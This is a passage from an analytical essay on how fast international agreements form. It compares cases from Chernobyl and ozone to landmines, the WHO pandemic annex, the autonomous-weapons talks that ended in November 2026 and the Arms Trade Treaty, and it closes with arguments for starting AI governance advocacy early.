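Their absence eventually weakened the treaty. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several of Russia's neighbours decided they needed mines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, and the mine-clearance charity MAG gave 10 January and 20 February 2026 as the exit dates for Finland and Poland. Hermon and Siekierski (2026), in *The Future of the Ottawa Treaty*, note that no country had withdrawn before. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members rejected the suspension. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, explains that the text has no provision for suspension and does not let a country leave while it is at war.

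ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 162 countries are still bound by the treaty and that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. The withdrawals can't explain that figure, because the first three took effect only in the last days of that year, and Myanmar and Syria, which never joined, had the most casualties.

Finland and Poland had fifteen years to consider the ban before they joined in 2012, so haste does not explain the exits. Slower talks that included Russia would probably have produced a much weaker ban or none at all.

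### Three and a half years, and an annex still missing

On 1 December 2021, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate an agreement on preventing and responding to pandemics. They planned to finish by May 2024 but did not adopt the Pandemic Agreement until 20 May 2025. The United States had stopped taking part by then, and it left the WHO in January 2026.

States adopted the pandemic agreement by postponing the hardest question, which was how to exchange pathogen samples and genetic sequences for vaccines. Scientists need both samples and sequences to develop vaccines, but developing countries have shared them in the past and then waited for vaccines that richer countries had bought. Under the agreement, participating drug companies are supposed to make 20 percent of their production available to WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. An annex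 must settle how the exchange will work, and the agreement cannot open for signature until states adopt that annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

Talks on the annex started in July 2025, and states missed the original deadline of May 2026 as well. WHO then appealed to heads of government in an *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026). After a two-week meeting in November, members said they still meant to finish, now in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

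Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes the dispute at the opening of that meeting. African countries insisted that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits must come together. They proposed that countries or regions keep control of samples and data, and that manufacturers sign contracts before using them. Some negotiators think this gives the suppliers less power than they hope, since companies may be able to get genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

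At the September session, delegates were also still discussing basic questions: what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", which laboratories and databases would take part, and who would sit on an advisory group. They did not reach consensus on any of these, though *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that positions were converging. A few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. That is a reasonable view for a country that fears giving up its samples in return for a promise that won't be kept.

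States moved faster on a narrower project. In June 2024, they amended the International Health Regulations, an existing treaty on reporting and responding to outbreaks, and the changes took effect in September 2025. Amendments to the regulations bind every member that does not object by a deadline, so governments did not each have to ratify them.

### What the fast cases had in common

| | Nuclear accidents | Ozone | Landmines | Pandemics |
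|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to adoption | 5 months from the accident | 9 months from the start of protocol talks | 11 months from Canada's challenge | 3.5 years from the mandate, without the annex |
| Shock | Chernobyl | Ozone hole, cause still unknown | No single event | COVID-19 |
| Prior groundwork | IAEA guidelines | 12 years of research, Vienna Convention | 4-year campaign, failed UN talks | Health regulations, 2011 deal on influenza |
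| Cost of compliance | Very low | Moderate, with gains for large producers | Low for most armies, high for mined countries | Potentially high for drug companies |
| Verification | None | Reports on production and trade | Reports, fact-finding missions | Mainly reports, with tracing of samples in dispute |
| Forum | IAEA | UN Environment Programme | Separate conference with voting | WHO, seeking consensus |
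| Who stayed outside | No major nuclear power for long | China and India until the early 1990s | United States, Russia, China | United States; nobody can join yet |
| Depth of duties | Report an accident | Halve CFC use, later end it | Total ban, destruction and clearance | Broad duties, central exchange unsettled |

A crisis alone can't explain the speed. COVID-19 was by far the largest shock of the four and led to the slowest agreement, while the landmine talks followed no sudden disaster. In Fearon's bargaining model, a crisis speeds up talks because it makes waiting harmful to governments, but only while they feel that harm. WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023, a year before the negotiators' first deadline. Negotiators finished the Chernobyl convention while people in Europe were still worried about contaminated milk.

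Preparation has a better record. In each of the fast cases, someone had done much of the work before the formal talks, and a usable text or plan was ready when governments became interested, a moment political scientists would call a policy window. But the pandemic negotiators also had earlier work to draw on. After Indonesia withheld bird flu samples in 2007, states took until 2011 to adopt a framework for exchanging influenza viruses and vaccines. That framework gave the negotiators a model for the annex, but they still disagree about how far to extend it.

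After Chernobyl, it clearly helped that the first agreements required little of states, as the slower convention on reactor safety suggests. But modest requirements don't explain how quickly states agreed to the landmine treaty, which is one of the strictest arms agreements ever adopted, or the ozone protocol, which required real cuts from the start.

A better explanation is that the states whose consent was needed had little left to disagree about. Reporting an accident placed little burden on any state. DuPont's change of position removed much of the American opposition to CFC limits, and the prospect of new markets eventually weakened Europe's. The landmine negotiators went ahead without the governments that objected most. The pandemic talks, by contrast, are largely about who will pay and who will benefit, like the dispute over deep-sea genetic material that delayed the high seas treaty.

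This explanation could become circular if we infer from a quick agreement that the disagreements must have been small. The ozone case is less open to this problem because the two sides were openly deadlocked in 1985, American industry changed its position in 1986, and the agreement followed in 1987. The other cases have no such clear sequence, and four agreements that differ in so many ways are too few to separate the effects of crisis, preparation and content.

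Three of the four cases were also chosen because they were fast, so they show that states can agree within months, but not how often they do so after a disaster. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The International Labour Organization took until 1993 to adopt its convention on preventing major industrial accidents, which entered into force in 1997.

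## Can states agree on rules before a technology is in use?

Nuclear reactors, CFCs and landmines had all been in use for decades before states agreed on the rules described above. Pre-emptive rules are rarer, but since 1899 states have banned bombing from balloons, nuclear weapons in orbit, warfare by changing the environment, and lasers designed to blind people. Armies had little use for most of these weapons, so the bans are weaker evidence for early advocacy than they appear.

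Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are a harder test because several military powers want them. Campaigners began calling for a ban in 2012, when some experts expected such weapons to be decades away. Fourteen years later, states have not agreed to write binding rules, and the weapons have reached the battlefield.

### Four earlier bans

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or similar new craft for five years. A committee had first approved a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American officer, persuaded delegates to add the time limit. He argued that nobody could steer a balloon or aim from one, but that better aircraft might later hit military targets precisely and shorten wars. The ban expired in 1905, less than two years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. States renewed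 it in 1907, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign, so for most of the major powers the ban lasted only while the weapon was nearly useless. In 1911, an Italian pilot bombed targets in Libya from an aeroplane.

The Outer Space Treaty has lasted much longer. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts in June 1966, and the treaty entered into force in October 1967. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and no state is known to have put one there. But a bomb in orbit would have been more expensive and less accurate than a long-range missile, and the treaty does not cover missiles that only pass through space. The Soviet Union deployed a missile designed to carry a warhead partway around the Earth in orbit. American officials accepted that this did not break the treaty, because the warhead would come down before completing a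 circuit.

The ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit may soon face a more serious test. In 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban.

The 1977 convention on environmental modification was only partly pre-emptive, because the American military had already seeded clouds over Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972 to flood enemy supply routes, with doubtful results. After journalists exposed the programme, the superpowers submitted identical drafts of a treaty in August 1975, and the convention entered into force in October 1978. It bans hostile changes to the environment only if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. It would therefore ban setting off an earthquake, which no army knew how to do, but might not ban making it rain on one road.

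The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the best evidence that a pre-emptive ban can stop a weapon an army is about to buy. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held expert meetings on it from 1989. By early 1995, the American army was close to producing a laser that soldiers could carry, and a Chinese company was advertising one. The campaign group Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes that May. The Pentagon, which had opposed a ban, changed its policy in September and cancelled the weapon in October, the month states adopted the protocol. The protocol entered into force in July 1998.

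Even this protocol required armies to give up only a little. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept the lasers they valued most, which they use to measure distances, guide bombs and disable an enemy's sensors.

States negotiated the laser protocol under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its parties decide by consensus. The talks on autonomous weapons have taken place under the same convention and the same rule, so the consensus rule can't fully explain why those talks have produced so much less.

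### From a report to a negotiating text

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report argued that machines could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers or judge whether an attack would do too much harm to civilians, and that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible. It cited predictions that such weapons were 20 to 30 years away. Two days later, the Pentagon issued a policy that required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but banned nothing. The report did not cause this policy, which the Pentagon must have started preparing long before the report came out.

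Several organisations then formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, according to PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*. Some of its leaders had worked on the landmine ban. That November, the CCW's parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they held their first talks in May 2014. The campaign got its subject onto an official agenda within a year, far faster than the supporters of the Marrakesh Treaty did.

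AI researchers joined the call for a ban in July 2015, when more than a thousand of them signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", and said that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". They argued that these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, would need no rare materials, so once one major power developed them they would become cheap and spread everywhere. The letter drew a lot of press coverage, and its forecast was better than the one in *Losing Humanity*, but no government is known to have changed its position because of it.

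In December 2016, the CCW's parties replaced their informal meetings with a formal group of governmental experts. The group first met in November 2017, after an earlier session was cancelled because of unpaid contributions from member states. By 2019 it had agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

The group's supporters expected more from the CCW's review conference in December 2021. Parties usually consider new protocols at these conferences, which are held every five years. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) reports that most parties asked for binding rules, while Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed them. UNA-UK, a British charity that belongs to the campaign, also named India among the states that had blocked progress at the experts' meeting just before. The conference told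 the experts only to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

The talks went worse the next year. In March 2022, after European sanctions made it hard for Russian officials to reach Geneva, Russia refused to adopt the agenda. Delegates spent two of the meeting's five days on the dispute and the other three in sessions without official standing. In July, Russia and India tried to stop campaign groups from speaking about the draft report.

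Measuring these talks in years is misleading because the experts meet so rarely. In 2022, most states wanted 20 days of meetings for the following year rather than 10, but Russia and a few others objected. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that publishes reports on the talks, the experts had two five-day sessions in 2026. At that rate, a decade of talks is about 100 working days.

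Frustrated supporters turned to the United Nations General Assembly, where states can vote. In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres and the head of the ICRC called on states to begin negotiating a binding treaty and "conclude such negotiations by 2026" (quoted in Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). In some later news reports, 2026 is the deadline for starting negotiations, which makes the missed target look less ambitious than it was.

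A few weeks later, 164 states voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject and five voted against, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*. But the resolution did not start negotiations. In 2024, a few states with large militaries demanded changes to the next resolution, and Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that this kept formal work on a treaty inside the CCW.

The expert group did make progress on a text. Its Dutch chair drew up a "rolling text", a list of possible treaty provisions, and revised it after each session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts that in September 2025 Brazil announced, on behalf of 42 states, that the text was a good enough basis for negotiations. The number of states backing this position grew from just over 40 to more than 70 in one week in March 2026, partly because a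 group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

### The November 2026 conference

The size of the majority depends on what states were asked. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries that supported a binding treaty in general. By September, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 that were ready to start negotiating, 70 of them parties to the CCW. On 29 October, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5 for a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", without specifying that the instrument should be binding. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

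Two proposals were ready before the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee handling the issue, suggested 30 days over two years, with a draft by 2028.

By the middle of the week, the campaign had published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist makes the weaker claim that the same 98 are "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Either way, the 98 were a large majority of the states taking part, since the CCW has 128 parties.

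But the text became weaker almost every time delegates revised it. The table follows Løvold's account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports of the final result agree with this account.

| When | Proposed mandate | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | – |
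| Thursday evening | The same, with weaker alternatives in brackets | Neither "negotiate" nor "protocol" was now certain |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | No longer a protocol |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions | Legal force left open |
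| By 3.30 a.m. | Elaborate an instrument by consensus | No "negotiate", no "prohibitions and restrictions" |

The experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will then decide, again by consensus, whether it should be binding.

Because decisions required consensus, the 98 supporters could not outvote Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States also opposed a mandate for binding rules and preferred voluntary ones.

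The rule also put more pressure to compromise on supporters of a treaty than on Russia and the United States. The experts' previous mandate was ending, so supporters risked losing the talks altogether if the conference failed, an outcome Russia and the United States could accept. Each time Russia rejected a draft, the majority had to choose between a weaker text and none. Delegations that feel they must reach an agreement will keep conceding to those that don't. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," the Brazilian ambassador said on the last day, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

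The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The experts' mandate has indeed advanced. In 2021, they could only elaborate "possible measures". In 2023, the parties told them to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now they are to produce the instrument itself. But this took five years, and states have not yet settled whether the instrument will be legally binding. The blinding-laser protocol took almost three years to enter into force after adoption. Even if the experts finish on time and the parties choose a binding protocol, a similar wait would mean it entered into force in about 2031.

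### Weapons in use while the talks went on

Some autonomous weapons have been in use for decades. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and in the 1990s Israel built a drone that searches for enemy radar and crashes into it. Campaigners were mainly worried about newer machines that could hunt people or vehicles where civilians might also be present.

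In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes the panel's description of this ability as "fire, forget and find". The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen and killed a person on its own. If one did, the killing came about eight years after *Losing Humanity* was published, rather than 20 to 30.

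The evidence has grown since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both armies jam the radio links that pilots use to control their drones, so a drone that can finish an attack without that link has an obvious advantage. The Straits Times reports that armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but that category includes systems in which a person still approves every strike. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few cases in conflict zones but are not in wide use.

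A treaty adopted soon could therefore still come before the weapons are in general use. The ICRC warns that the weapons will be far harder to contain after that. This is the Collingridge dilemma on a short timescale. Governments know much more about how the weapons work than they did in 2012, and some now depend on that knowledge in a war.

Voluntary restraint did not hold in the meantime either. After staff protests in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. Its parent company dropped the promise in February 2025.

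### Did the campaign fail?

The campaign against autonomous weapons originally wanted a ban before the weapons existed, but there is no ban. Its demands have also changed. Human Rights Watch now proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. According to Stop Killer Robots, the text under discussion in Geneva does not address the proposed ban on targeting people.

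This doesn't show that the campaign started too early. A campaign that began in 2020 would have had less time and faced governments that had already invested more. Nothing in the record suggests that the objectors would have been easier to persuade later. The more plausible criticism is that campaigners stayed too long in a forum where any opponent could block them.

Supporters of the campaign can reply that it built a majority, which states could now use elsewhere. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate rose from 42 to 76. Stop Killer Robots points out that some of them have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, so the group includes countries with something to give up. It is unclear how much of this growth the campaign caused. It lobbied governments and helped bring them together, but Costa Rica, Austria, Sierra Leone and others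 organised their own regional or international conferences, and news from Ukraine was probably persuasive too.

The majority has three ways around the veto:

- **A conference under the CCW.** Article 8 of the convention allows a majority of the parties, currently 65, to call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that say they are ready would be enough. But the article also says that such a conference must adopt protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could use this to claim a veto at the end instead of the beginning.
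- **The General Assembly.** It can start negotiations by a vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.
- **Separate talks.** Willing governments can negotiate on their own, as they did for the landmine treaty.

*An Agenda for Action* recommends either of the last two. It argues that the earlier treaties succeeded because the participants shared a goal, voted, set deadlines and let campaign groups take part.

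However, supporters have threatened for years to negotiate elsewhere. Human Rights Watch (2019) told the CCW's parties that if they would not negotiate, willing states would "move down another path". Campaigners repeated the warning after the failed conference in 2021 and again in 2023, when they declared that the CCW could make no further progress. Each time, governments returned to the CCW in Geneva. A state that says it is ready to negotiate in the CCW has not promised to join talks elsewhere that the United States opposes, and some of the 76 would probably drop out.

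Governments also have good reason to hesitate, because a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind some of the main developers of autonomous weapons. Such a treaty might still create a stigma that affects states outside it, as supporters hope. But five of Russia's neighbours have just left the landmine treaty because they felt threatened, and autonomous drones are probably more useful to an army than mines.

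The most pessimistic explanation is that no campaign could have changed the objectors' minds. Russia says humanitarian law already covers these weapons. In 2022, Russia, India and the United States argued that the weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia added that machines do not panic. Governments have little reason to accept a ban they may not be able to verify when they see a military advantage in a weapon and a rival is also developing it. Software can turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one, so an inspector could not easily tell the two apart.

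Some governments have changed position, though. Campaigners counted India and Britain among the blockers in 2021, and India voted against the General Assembly's resolution in 2023, but neither was among the five states that voted no in October 2026. The United States shifted the other way, voting for the 2023 resolution and against the 2026 one, although the later resolution went further. These changes suggest that not every objector's position was fixed from the start.

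For Russia and the United States, the pessimistic explanation still fits the evidence better than the other two. Russia has persistently obstructed the talks since at least 2022, and the American government opposed binding rules in 2021 and 2026, under presidents from different parties. The Pentagon's change of policy on blinding lasers in 1995 is the best counterexample, because it followed public pressure and led to a ban in the same forum. But the lasers were a minor weapon that the American army could do without, and neither the United States nor Russia now sees autonomous drones that way.

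## What can advocates gain by starting early?

Starting early can bring advocates closer to a treaty, but it does not guarantee one. The campaign against autonomous weapons got its subject onto an official agenda within a year and still has no treaty. An early start gives talks more years to succeed, and gives supporters time to recruit allies, learn the subject and draft a text. It may also let them act before powerful groups have much to lose. The evidence is much stronger for some of these gains than for others.

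### What three extra years are worth

An invented example shows how much the extra time could matter. Suppose talks have a 10 percent chance of succeeding in any year, and an agreement is useful only if it comes before a certain date. The chance that talks fail n years in a row is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance they succeed within n years is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Talks that start four years before the date have a 34 percent chance of succeeding in time. If advocates get them started three years earlier, the chance rises to 52 percent.

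But an early start may also provoke opposition that lowers the yearly chance to some smaller number, q. Starting early still pays only if

1 − (1 − q)⁷ > 1 − 0.9⁴, which means q > 1 − 0.9^(4/7) ≈ 0.058

If opposition cuts the yearly chance below about 5.8 percent, it cancels the gain from the three extra years. The table repeats the calculation with other invented numbers.

| Yearly chance | Years of talks, late or early start | Success with late start | Success with early start | Yearly chance at which the gain is gone |
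|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 or 7 | 34% | 52% | 5.8% |
| 3% | 4 or 7 | 11% | 19% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 2 or 5 | 19% | 41% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 15 or 18 | 79% | 85% | 8.4% |

In the third row, each period is two years shorter, because a treaty usually takes at least that long to enter into force after adoption. Here the extra time more than doubles the chance of success. The last row already allows plenty of time, so three more years add little, and even mild opposition would cancel the gain. The argument for starting early is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to need rules soon.

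The model counts a vague declaration and a strict treaty as the same success, although a weak early agreement could lead to a better one, as the first ozone treaty did, or be adopted instead of one. The model also assumes the same chance of success every year. If the chance were only 2 percent in each of the three extra years and 10 percent a year after that, starting early would raise the total from 34 percent to just 38 percent. Finally, the model starts when governments begin talks, but advocates usually start long before that.

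### Being ready when governments take notice

Advocates have a much better chance of success in some years than in others. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book by the American political scientist John Kingdon, tried to explain why, using interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that three things develop largely independently. Problems gain or lose attention, for example after an accident. Specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. Politics changes with elections, new officials and the public mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change lets a proposal's supporters bring all three together, and it usually closes soon afterwards.

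Specialists may need to produce solutions before policymakers notice the problem, because attention tends to move on before anyone can work out the options from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). People often imagine that the problem comes first. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon's description of successful advocates, who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

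The fast agreements fit this account. The experts who wrote the Chernobyl convention could work from guidelines from the previous year, and the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol could build on years of groundwork.

Preparation doesn't open the window, though. One of the analysts Kingdon interviewed, quoted in Crossley's (2022) *The opening of a policy window*, compared advocates to surfers waiting for a big wave, who have to be ready to paddle when it comes. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone can use them, and *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) notes that governments never adopt some of the policies that reach their agendas.

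Kingdon also studied a single national government, but a treaty needs several governments to be willing at about the same time. If two governments each have a window open one year in five, and the windows are unrelated, both will be open in the same year only once in 25 years on average. A shared shock such as Chernobyl makes an overlap more likely. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and 'pragmatic engagement'*, a study of the Obama administration's 2009 change of policy towards Myanmar, suggests that foreign policy windows vary in size and may be harder to use than the success stories imply.

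### How support spreads between states

Early advocates may also change what governments consider acceptable. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, studied how norms, meaning shared standards of proper behaviour, spread among states. They described three stages:

1. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of governments.
2. Once enough governments have accepted the norm, others follow quickly, in what Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade. Some want to be seen as legitimate, and some want to fit in or be well thought of.
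3. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

Votes for women are their main example. Twenty countries gave women the vote in the 82 years after the 1848 women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, every country that gave women the vote did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some did so with no domestic pressure.

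If other norms spread like this, most of the waiting comes at the beginning, when campaigners seem to be making no progress. That would be a good reason to start early. However, this norm succeeded, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many never reach the second stage. They also acknowledge that no theory explains when or why the turning point comes. Also, a country lost nothing by letting women vote before its neighbours did, but it usually does lose something by giving up a weapon that its neighbours keep.

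Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, as a rough rule, that a cascade seldom starts before a third of all states have accepted the norm. About 60 states supported the landmine ban by May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty that December. (Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states ratified it that month, but those were signatures.) Which states accept the norm also matters. Some are critical because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain, for example, were critical to the landmine ban because they made landmines, and both came out in favour of the treaty in mid-1997.

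About two-fifths of the United Nations' members, 76 states, are ready to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, so the campaign has passed the one-third mark. But the United States and Russia, which are critical states for the treaty, oppose binding rules. When only a few countries make a technology, a campaign can win over most of the world and still lack the support of the governments it needs.

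A norm can put some pressure even on governments that reject it. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States kept explaining why it needed mines in South Korea, which it would not have done if nobody had objected to them. Opposition from a great power may also give smaller countries a chance to lead, which seems to have helped the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

Starting early should help most when nobody yet depends on the technology. In Fearon's bargaining model, states settle sooner when it matters less whose preferred deal they choose, and it probably matters less before companies have built factories or armies have bought weapons. But governments also lose less by waiting at that stage, so they have less reason to settle. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit took sixteen months from the first drafts to entry into force, which suggests that the lower stakes can outweigh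 the weaker pressure to settle when the technology has little military value. The ban is weaker evidence about a technology that governments already expect to be valuable.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. Its supporters began working for it almost ten years before the United Nations took up the idea, so the treaty is a useful case for judging what they gained by starting early.

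Oscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, made the first proposal in 1995, according to a letter from peace laureates reproduced by Amnesty International (2021). In New York in May 1997, he and other laureates launched a code of conduct for arms exports. One of them was the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, whose *AFSC Joins Nobel Peace Laureate Effort* (1997) records the laureates' hope that the code would become the basis of an international agreement.

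| Step | Date | Years since the code |
|---|---|---|
| Laureates launch their code | May 1997 | 0 |
| Campaigners circulate a draft convention | July 2001 | 4.1 |
| Control Arms campaign starts | October 2003 | 6.4 |
| First UN resolution on a treaty | December 2006 | 9.5 |
| Negotiating mandate | December 2009 | 12.5 |
| Adoption | April 2013 | 15.8 |
| Entry into force | December 2014 | 17.6 |

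The early call did not get the subject onto the United Nations' agenda quickly. The laureates were probably not the main cause of the code that the European Union adopted in June 1998, though they had called a strong European code "an essential building block" for theirs. European governments had already agreed on common criteria for arms exports in 1991 and 1992, and a new British government was keen on a code.

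The years before 2006 did more to build a coalition. Amnesty International helped draft the laureates' code and asked its members in over 100 countries to bring it to governments' attention, according to *International Code of Conduct on Arms Transfers* by its chairperson, Waltz (1997). Amnesty also helped found Control Arms, which says more than a million people supported its call for a treaty. Arias became president of Costa Rica again in May 2006, and that year the country was one of seven to sponsor the first resolution. The day before the committee vote in October, fifteen laureates urged governments to support it. Amnesty International UK's *Nobel Peace Prize laureates support call for an Arms Treaty* reports that most of the world's governments had already promised to do so.

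In December 2006, 153 states voted for the resolution and only the United States voted against it. The American position changed after the 2008 election. In October 2009, the Obama administration announced that it would support negotiations if they worked by consensus, and the General Assembly approved a mandate on those terms two months later. Campaigners had not caused the change of government, but they already had a proposal and the support of many states when it came.

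The laureates' first text was less useful. Their code would have stopped exports to governments that denied their citizens democratic rights, and the treaty contains no such rule. The treaty bans exports that a state knows would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, the exporting state must weigh the risks and refuse if there is an "overriding" risk of serious harm. The negotiators' own draft, from a conference that failed in July 2012, helped them most. Woolcott, the Australian diplomat who chaired the second conference in March 2013, recalls in *Arms Trade Treaty* that delegates came back knowing that draft intimately. He had only nine working days to finish the text.

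Iran, North Korea and Syria then blocked consensus. The resolution that set up the conference had required Woolcott to report the outcome to the General Assembly, so supporters could take the same text there for a vote. The Assembly adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The mandate for the negotiations on autonomous weapons includes no such route.

The Arms Trade Treaty had 61 ratifications when it entered into force, according to Global Issues' *Years in the Making, Arms Trade Treaty Enters into Force* (2014). China joined in 2020. Two of the largest arms exporters are not bound by it. Russia never signed, and the United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

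Both Woolcott and Control Arms give the laureates and campaigners much of the credit for the 2006 resolution. Both were participants, but their account is plausible because the same people and organisations appear at nearly every step. It is less clear what would have happened if the laureates had waited until 2003. The campaign might have been weaker without the earlier network, or the treaty might have arrived on the same date anyway, since the American position changed only in 2009. Advocates acted before governments did, but they were responding to a harm that already existed, as with the Marrakesh Treaty.

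### Moving people from research to advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the American Congress for AI safety laws, argued in May 2025 that advocates of AI rules should not wait. Green-Lowe estimated that three people researched American AI governance for every one who advocated for it, and thought the ratio should be reversed. Companies profit from releasing a system early while other people bear much of the risk. Green-Lowe believed that researchers already understood this problem well enough and that only political pressure would fix it.

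The argument depends partly on how long regulation takes. Even a bill with strong support from both parties, introduced that month, would probably not have produced working regulations before October 2027. No bill had such support, and Green-Lowe thought building it might take three years, so rules would not begin to change companies' behaviour until about 2030. By then, the companies might be too important to the economy and the armed forces for the government to control. A treaty would take longer because other governments would also have to agree.

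Green-Lowe also responded to several arguments for waiting. One is that a law written now would soon be out of date. Green-Lowe replied that it would still protect people in the meantime, and that an office could update its technical limits. If the technology is going to change even faster, waiting would not make the law easier to write. Another argument is that advocates are inexperienced. Green-Lowe's reply was that they learn mainly by practising.

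The most important reply, from Green-Lowe, is that opponents will appear whenever advocates make a proposal, and starting early only makes them visible sooner. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. A bill takes months to pass and a company can organise a publicity campaign in weeks, so no serious bill could get through unnoticed. If Green-Lowe is right, q stays at 10 percent in the calculation above and the extra years are pure gain.

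Readers who replied to Green-Lowe disputed some of this. One argued that working mainly with the Biden administration was enough to turn Republicans against measures they had held no strong view on. Green-Lowe thought the hostility was shallower than that, but agreed that advocates should have insisted on support from both parties. If timing and choice of allies can change the number of opponents, q may well fall.

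Another reader expected that investment would move to countries with lighter rules, and that American cloud companies would offer Chinese models if they could not easily train their own. Green-Lowe answered that avoiding a large risk of catastrophe would be worth losing a little American influence. The reader's objection is weaker against international rules, which would apply in more of the places investment might go.

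A third reader thought technical AI safety research might be more promising than trying to outlobby an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars, though the two need such different people that it makes sense to fund both. Green-Lowe did not object to technical research and wanted to move people only out of policy research.

Green-Lowe's group stood to benefit from more money for advocacy, and the evidence is mostly about American laws. One example also shows how much depends on luck. In the summer of 2001, Congress was seriously considering a bill of rights for medical patients. After the attacks of 11 September, attention moved to national security and the bill died, although its supporters had campaigned about as well as the supporters of a tax cut that passed earlier that year.

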